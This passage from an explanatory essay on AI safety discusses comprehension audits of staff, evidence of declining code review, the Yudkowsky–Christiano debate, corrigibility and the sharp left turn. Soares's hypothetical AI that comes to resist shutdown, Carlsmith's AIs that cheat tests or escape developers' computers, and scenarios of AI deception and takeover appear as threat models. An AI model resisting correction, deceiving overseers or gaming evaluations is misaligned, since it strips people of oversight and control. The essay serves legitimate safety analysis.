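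A sudden collapse would therefore be easier to detect than the start of a gradual decline. If understanding suddenly fell so far that half of all contributions would fail an audit, seven audits would be enough to detect it, and they would take less than four weeks. But the company would have had no early warning, and work approved in those weeks might already be in use. With a gradual decline, auditors could watch for minor gaps in understanding, which they would record even when a team passed.

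### Evidence that people are reviewing less

Bodkin and colleagues support their proposal with data from open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review each other's changes. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. The data cover 224 organisations and 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter.

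By the end of the period, regular contributors typically submitted 183% more code. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The share was lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their 2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest.

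If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before on almost three times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. The comparison is rough because it sets a typical contributor's output against a rate for all changes combined. But it suggests that reviewers were spreading similar effort over much more work, and that counting approvals can hide a decline, since the share of ordinary changes that people reviewed stayed almost the same.

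Reviews became rarest for accounts that used automated tools to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in 2024, but less than 30% by 2026. Part of the drop occurred because the mix of active projects shifted. Among projects active throughout, the share fell only to about 40%. The researchers identified these accounts by their volume of work, not by evidence of AI use.

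Leading AI companies may work differently from open-source projects, and none has published measures of how well its staff understand AI-written work. Anthropic and OpenAI report how often people step in to correct AI agents, but a person may step in because they understand the code or just because it produced the wrong result. Neither company has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger a limit.

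### Objections to the audits

Companies might weaken the audits to keep up with competitors, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access might be reluctant to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a law requiring audits by auditors the company doesn't choose. They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to admit outside evaluators, though neither has agreed to have its staff's understanding tested.

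Audits might also turn employees into scapegoats for systems they can't control. Bodkin and colleagues therefore make understanding a team's shared responsibility and forbid managers from using audit results in performance reviews. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, so the prospect of an audit might improve employees' checking before any meeting takes place.

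A more basic objection is that AI could review AI's work, so people wouldn't need to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that such review is adequate, and that people should stay involved until someone makes a strong safety case for replacing them. But if the audits became a permanent requirement, they would limit AI research to what people can explain, even if AI could safely do more. The loss would be especially large if people's understanding declined long before AI's work became unsafe. Whether it would be worth accepting depends partly on whether people must solve alignment before going further.

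Value-laden choices pose a further problem, because understanding a plan isn't the same as judging it well. Under the proposed grading rules, mistakes of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension. A committee might be able to explain every line of two budgets and still choose the worse one. The auditors also have to understand the work well enough to recognise a bad answer. If AI systems produced work that no expert could understand, the auditors would reach their own evaluation limit.

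Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of staff time. Two auditors would independently grade each contribution and would need to agree at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found no gaps, it could mean that the staff understood their work, or that the audits couldn't detect gaps in their understanding.

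## Must alignment be solved before the limit is reached?

Audits, pauses and staged hand-overs all assume that people can learn from their mistakes as AI improves. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes this, arguing that alignment has to work the first time an AI becomes capable of killing everyone, because nobody would be left to try again. Nate Soares made a related argument the same year in *A central AI alignment problem*, and the two wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

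Applied to the limit of human evaluation, the argument has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are beyond the limit.
2. Some mistakes beyond the limit are impossible to correct.
3. Small errors in an AI's values are disastrous.
4. Tests before the limit don't show how an AI will behave after it.

If all four are true, people need a reliable method of alignment before they reach the limit. This argument is a reconstruction, because Yudkowsky writes about the point at which AI becomes deadly. People might lose the ability to judge AI's work before or after that point. If they lost it first, they might approve some bad health budgets but would survive the mistakes. If AI became deadly first, they could still recognise a deadly plan, provided the AI showed it to them. The argument is strongest for systems past both points.

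Yudkowsky connects the two points by claiming that people can't check the outputs that matter most. He thinks someone will have to use AI for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop every other developer from building a deadly system. His example, which he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. If people can't already carry out such an act themselves, the AI's plan must rely on facts they don't know, so they can't work out all its consequences. Similarly, someone in the thirteenth century could study an air conditioner's design and still not see why the air comes out cold.

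Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research. He also doubts that anyone needs a pivotal act, because he thinks AI systems could make the world safer through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous.

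Christiano's reply is convincing for proofs and programs, but it isn't clear that checking the weight a budget gives to severe illness is any easier than choosing it. In a footnote, he lists the related problem that some bad actions might have no consequences people can recognise for many years, and by then the world might be too complicated for them to judge.

### Could people stop before the limit?

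Yudkowsky expects competition to push people past any safe stopping point. He estimates that within two years of the leading developer being able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that an agreement among the most powerful developers would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He also thinks a careful developer wouldn't help by building only weak systems, because a weak system, though safe, doesn't stop a rival from building a dangerous one.

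Christiano accepts much of this. He expects AI to become far more capable than people, with no strong technical barrier around the human level. He also agrees that deciding not to build powerful AI would require the kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clearer.

None of these reasons depends on whether the limit is sharp or gradual. People might find a sharp limit easier to respect if they knew where it was, because developers could use every system short of it and a treaty could specify it. If people's ability to evaluate AI declines gradually, no point stands out as the place to stop, and each developer can argue that one more step will make little difference.

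Nobody knows where the limit is, and the most useful systems may be just beyond it. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* says the difficulty is stopping at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. Any plan to use AI systems as researchers to prepare for stronger AI depends on being able to stop there.

### First critical tries

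Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first use of an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Such an AI might be able to manipulate anyone it talks to, or break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but no one would survive a fatal mistake to learn from it. He thinks alignment is possible, and says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

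Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the idea of a first critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He notes that people also learn from failures that don't end the world, such as catching an AI that tries to take over. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much smaller failure, but OpenAI could study it and change its training. People sometimes get complicated things, such as the moon landing, right the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks a central part of the worry is that AI may not allow this kind of practice.

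Christiano agrees that people must get the first critical try right, but he thinks they can learn useful things before it. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and set standards for understanding a model's internal workings. He thinks the harder problem is institutional, because companies can sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. The later post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes Sam Marks, who similarly suggests that people could get some chances to learn before the first critical try, since AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it.

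Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the remaining problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI in situations where it couldn't cause a catastrophe, but they need it to behave well in situations where it could, and they can't safely test that directly. This isn't always hard. For example, Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. The AI also only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every one people can imagine.

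But several features of AI make the problem harder. An AI might work against the tests, and its internal workings are hard to understand. Developers may not be able to produce the behaviour they want even when they can recognise it, and they can't create some of the situations they would like to test, such as a world where cancer has already been cured. The evaluation limit matters because developers may also misjudge the AI's behaviour in safe situations. If they can't tell honest work from clever cheating, they may reward cheating and give the AI worse motives. An AI that sometimes cheats won't necessarily try to take over the world, and Carlsmith says nobody knows which flaws in training lead to which dangers.

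Each later jump in capability is another attempt at alignment that could fail. If ten jumps each carried a 5% risk of disaster, people would have about a 60% chance of surviving all ten. But Carlsmith points out that a successful first jump is evidence that the method works, and that the resulting AI could help prepare for the next jump. If the risk started at 5% and halved after each success, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 90%.

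Irreversible mistakes are a problem even when human judgement declines gradually. In the toy formula, a health committee that must make one irreversible choice at a capability gap of 4 is far more likely to choose wrongly with a gradual decline than with a sharp limit. At a gap of 6, the sharp limit is worse. So a gradual limit can be more dangerous when the choice comes early. It gives more warning, but the warning helps only if people use the time to find a solution or avoid making the choice.

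On the other hand, people could survive a sharp limit without an advance solution if they could reverse everything they did beyond it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes such a strategy for early general AI systems. It argues that developers can learn to catch and fix misalignment with safeguards, even if they can't solve alignment. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* accepts that the risk is serious, but denies that people are doomed if powerful AI arrives before anyone has worked out how to align it. Such safeguards still require a person or trusted system to notice the misalignment.

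### Does an AI need exactly the right values?

Yudkowsky's case doesn't depend on the claim that value is fragile, meaning that a small error in an AI's goals could destroy most of what people care about. He says he would accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could do what was needed. Soares agrees, and thinks it is harder to point an AI at any chosen goal than to choose the goal. He would give the first powerful systems simple, limited goals aimed at ending the immediate danger, and leave the question of what people value to some more reliable process later.

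Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways to align a powerful AI. The first is to build one that wants exactly what people would want after ideal reflection, and so never needs correction, but he thinks human values are much too complicated to teach on the first try. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which people can still correct, so it doesn't need to have human values exactly right. If a corrigible AI gave severe illness slightly too little weight, the health committee could tell it to use a different weight.

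Yudkowsky considers corrigibility the more promising of the two, but still unworkable. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. He compares corrigibility to training an AI that is good at arithmetic to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. The AI might give that answer in training, but it would probably drop the exception on new problems. He adds that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down.

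Christiano considers MIRI's failure weak evidence, since few people have worked on the problem and other research fields routinely solve problems that MIRI probably couldn't. He thinks that people bred to be friendly and corrigible, as animals are bred for chosen traits, would probably stay that way across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of these people managed the breeding carefully, he expects the breeding would break down only far beyond current human abilities. His argument relies on guesses about an imaginary experiment, as does much of the case against corrigibility.

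Some of what people need from a corrigible AI may also be easy to specify. Carlsmith points out that sabotage, escaping from the developer's computers and attacking people would plainly violate almost any reasonable instructions. He is fairly optimistic about writing instructions that rule out such behaviour, though he acknowledges some subtler cases. It is harder to make the AI follow those instructions when it has a real opportunity to take over.

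Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that obedience would be enough. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he gives the example of research on dangerous viruses, where he thinks the risk of catastrophic leaks far outweighs the benefits. Governments fund some of this research, and an AI that simply did what people wanted wouldn't stop them. To persuade them to stop, an AI would need better judgement than theirs, which it couldn't get by copying their preferences.

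The evaluation limit also weakens corrigibility, because people can correct an AI only if someone notices that it has made a mistake. A corrigible AI would point out the mistakes it recognised, but it might not recognise an error in its own values. The committee could then be free to change the weight for severity without knowing that it should. Corrigibility would still be valuable, because people might discover the error years later and correct it then, unless the damage was already permanent.

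### The sharp left turn

A sharp limit most strongly supports the last premise, because a good record before an abrupt failure is weak evidence of what will happen afterward. An abrupt change in the AI itself would have the same effect.

Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", an abrupt change in which an AI becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, such as physics, biotechnology and psychology, but its good behaviour doesn't carry over in the same way. In his example, a fictional company, OpenMind, trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI follows instructions, lets its operators remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly, so OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes much more general. It keeps its reasoning skills and works out that being shut down would stop it from reaching its goals, so it starts trying to avoid shutdown.

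Soares thinks good reasoning carries over because the same methods work in every subject and for every goal, so many different kinds of training push an AI towards them. He thinks nothing pushes its goals as strongly towards what people want. Yudkowsky similarly argues that training can correct an AI's false beliefs, because they make its predictions fail, but that nothing in training reveals the difference if its goals match people's in every test and differ elsewhere.

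Both compare AI to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish for descendants as such. Once people could reason well enough, they invented contraception. Natural selection had applied a single standard for a very long time, and people still didn't adopt it as their own goal.

Yudkowsky adds that some problems can't appear early, because an AI can't face a real opportunity to overpower its developers until it is able to. He also guesses that deliberate deception would appear about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, so about half of them would appear after the AI had learned to deceive. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they fail to solve it, the later problems make no difference, because people will already have lost. If they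 succeed, they can study the later problems with an AI that isn't deceiving them.

The sharp left turn is a change in the AI, but it could make its overseers' judgement fail suddenly. As in the earlier example of a software upgrade, a large jump in capability can reduce overseers' accuracy to near chance overnight, even if that accuracy declines gradually as the gap between them and the AI widens. A change in the AI's goals would also make process evaluation unreliable.

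Christiano doubts that any of this will happen so abruptly. Developers train AI continuously as it becomes more capable, so he doesn't think good behaviour has to survive one enormous jump in capability. Training also rewards systems for doing impressive things, which makes it hard for an AI to hide its abilities while it waits for an opportunity. He expects people to see an AI that can do something slightly less impressive before there is one that can design molecular machines. He also expects AI to greatly speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

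Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge go further, according to Byrnes, and argue that alignment will carry over better than capability does. People often know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could therefore apply them to technologies nobody had invented yet. The argument works well for plagues, but it is less reassuring for questions where the preferences an AI could learn now might differ from those people would reach after long reflection.

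Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor comparison, so he offers another. He imagines a designer called Ev who creates human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury, and tests them in the Africa of the time, where they do well. When she comes back in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. The human brain has hardly changed, but people have kept producing ideas, retaining the ones that made sense and building on them. This created situations in which Ev had never tested them.

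Byrnes expects future AI to do the same in every field. Experiments would show it whether its plans worked, but nothing would show it whether it still had the aims its developers intended. He agrees that people can supervise AI much more closely than Ev supervised humans, and that this could make a big difference. But he expects that AI will eventually work through the cycle of new ideas mostly without people, and he is pessimistic about what happens then.

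His version of the left turn isn't very sharp. He would bet that it takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, though he expects people to waste the time. In his early 2025 review, he thought no publicly available model could yet go through this cycle by itself to any significant degree. The rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads suggests that the change could be quick but not instantaneous. But people still supervise that research, so we can't tell from this rise what the AI's goals would be without supervision.

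A reader told Byrnes that steady progress should give people experience with each generation of AI, which would provide some warning. Byrnes answered that today's models can't settle the question because the sharp left turn hasn't happened yet. Soares likewise says he learns little from AI systems doing well on moral questions, and that sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late. He would change his mind if scientists came to understand intelligence better, or if AI passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He can't say in advance which levels, so his view is hard to test, though it could still be true.

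A comment on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* distinguishes how hard alignment is from whether it carries over to more capable systems. Good results with today's models could show that alignment is easy at their level of capability without showing that it will hold in more capable ones.

### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Some people expect an abrupt change because they think a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Like Christiano in his argument about overseers, they make a comparison to universal computation, the ability to run any program, which a machine either has or lacks. They argue that a mind, likewise, can either form new concepts for any subject and plan with them, or only recombine what it already knows. If so, testing systems without general intelligence would teach us little about systems that have it.

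On this view, there might still be a short period in which an AI was general but too weak to be dangerous, much as humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built cities. Researchers could study such an AI, but they might fail to recognise it. A model trained on nearly every kind of problem people know can solve an apparently new one by adapting an old solution, so success doesn't prove that it is general. Most of a weak general AI's behaviour would also come from habits it learned before it became general, and experiments might only teach researchers about those. The weak period might never happen, because current models already have so much knowledge and computing power that the first general one could be far more capable than people.

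The comparison with computers can also support the opposite conclusion. A machine needs very little to be capable of universal computation, and engineers built such machines decades ago without producing anything like a human mind. Computers then improved gradually for a long time. It also seems odd to say that today's language models have no general intelligence at all. If researchers could find enough problems that familiar methods can't solve, they could test successive models on them and look for a jump in scores. A steady rise would count against the all-or-nothing view.

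People's ability to evaluate AI may decline gradually even if general intelligence is all or nothing. The first general AI might write a health budget that is only slightly harder to judge than its predecessor's. The argument that a sudden change inside the AI would make human judgement fail suddenly therefore holds only if the AI's work also becomes much harder to judge soon afterwards.

### When is stopping worth the cost?

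People may have to decide whether to stop before they know which kind of limit they face. Let q be the probability that the limit is sharp, C the cost of stopping, and L the loss from crossing a sharp limit unprepared. C includes the medical treatments and other benefits that people would go without. If carrying on is harmless when the limit is gradual, its expected loss is qL, and stopping is better when

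q > C / L

If C = 5 and L = 100, in the same units, stopping is better when the probability of a sharp limit is above 5%. Someone who thinks a gradual limit is ten times as likely as a sharp one puts the probability of a sharp limit at about 9%, so they still have reason to stop. Christiano's judgement that sharp gains in capability are unlikely therefore wouldn't by itself justify carrying on.

The 5% threshold applies to the total risk from all the upgrades ahead. The threshold for a single upgrade is lower, because each upgrade provides only part of the total benefit. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a sharp limit, spread evenly over the next ten upgrades, and each upgrade provides a tenth of the benefit. The next upgrade then has a 2% chance of crossing the limit, which is above its threshold of 0.5%, so the developer should stop. If the developer compared the 2% with the 5% threshold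 instead, it would continue even though the total risk is four times that threshold.

The rule assumes that the gradual path is safe and that stopping is possible. Both assumptions are doubtful. A gradual decline can also end in disaster if people ignore it or face an irreversible choice. Call the probability of such a disaster r, and suppose it would cost as much as crossing a sharp limit unprepared. Stopping may also fail to remove all the danger, because a rival could carry on or the developer could start again without having learned anything. If stopping removes a share e of the total risk, it is better when

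e × [q + (1 − q) × r] > C / L

The table shows how high the probability of a sharp limit must be before stopping is better, again with C = 5 and L = 100.

| Share of the risk that stopping removes (e) | Gradual path is safe (r = 0) | 3% risk on gradual path | 5% risk on gradual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 25% | 22.7% | 21.1% |

If stopping removes all the risk and the gradual path has a 5% chance of disaster, stopping is at least as good as carrying on, even if the limit is certainly gradual. But if stopping removes less than 5% of the risk, carrying on is better, even if the limit is certainly sharp.

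The rule also assumes that crossing a sharp limit unprepared always causes the full loss. If alignment methods developed on weaker systems had a 50% chance of working beyond the limit, the threshold on a safe gradual path would double, from 5% to 10%. The threshold also depends on L. Someone who counts all future generations might set L at 5,000 instead of 100. That would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.1%, and almost any doubt would justify stopping. Soares rejects arguments that rely on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, and says he thinks the probability of catastrophe is very large.

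The case for stopping also conflicts with the premise that people will inevitably build systems beyond the limit. If they will do so whatever any one developer decides, stopping only gains time, and a developer might do more good by spending the same money on alignment research. If all developers could agree to stop and keep to the agreement, they would still need to solve alignment before crossing the limit, but they would no longer have a deadline.
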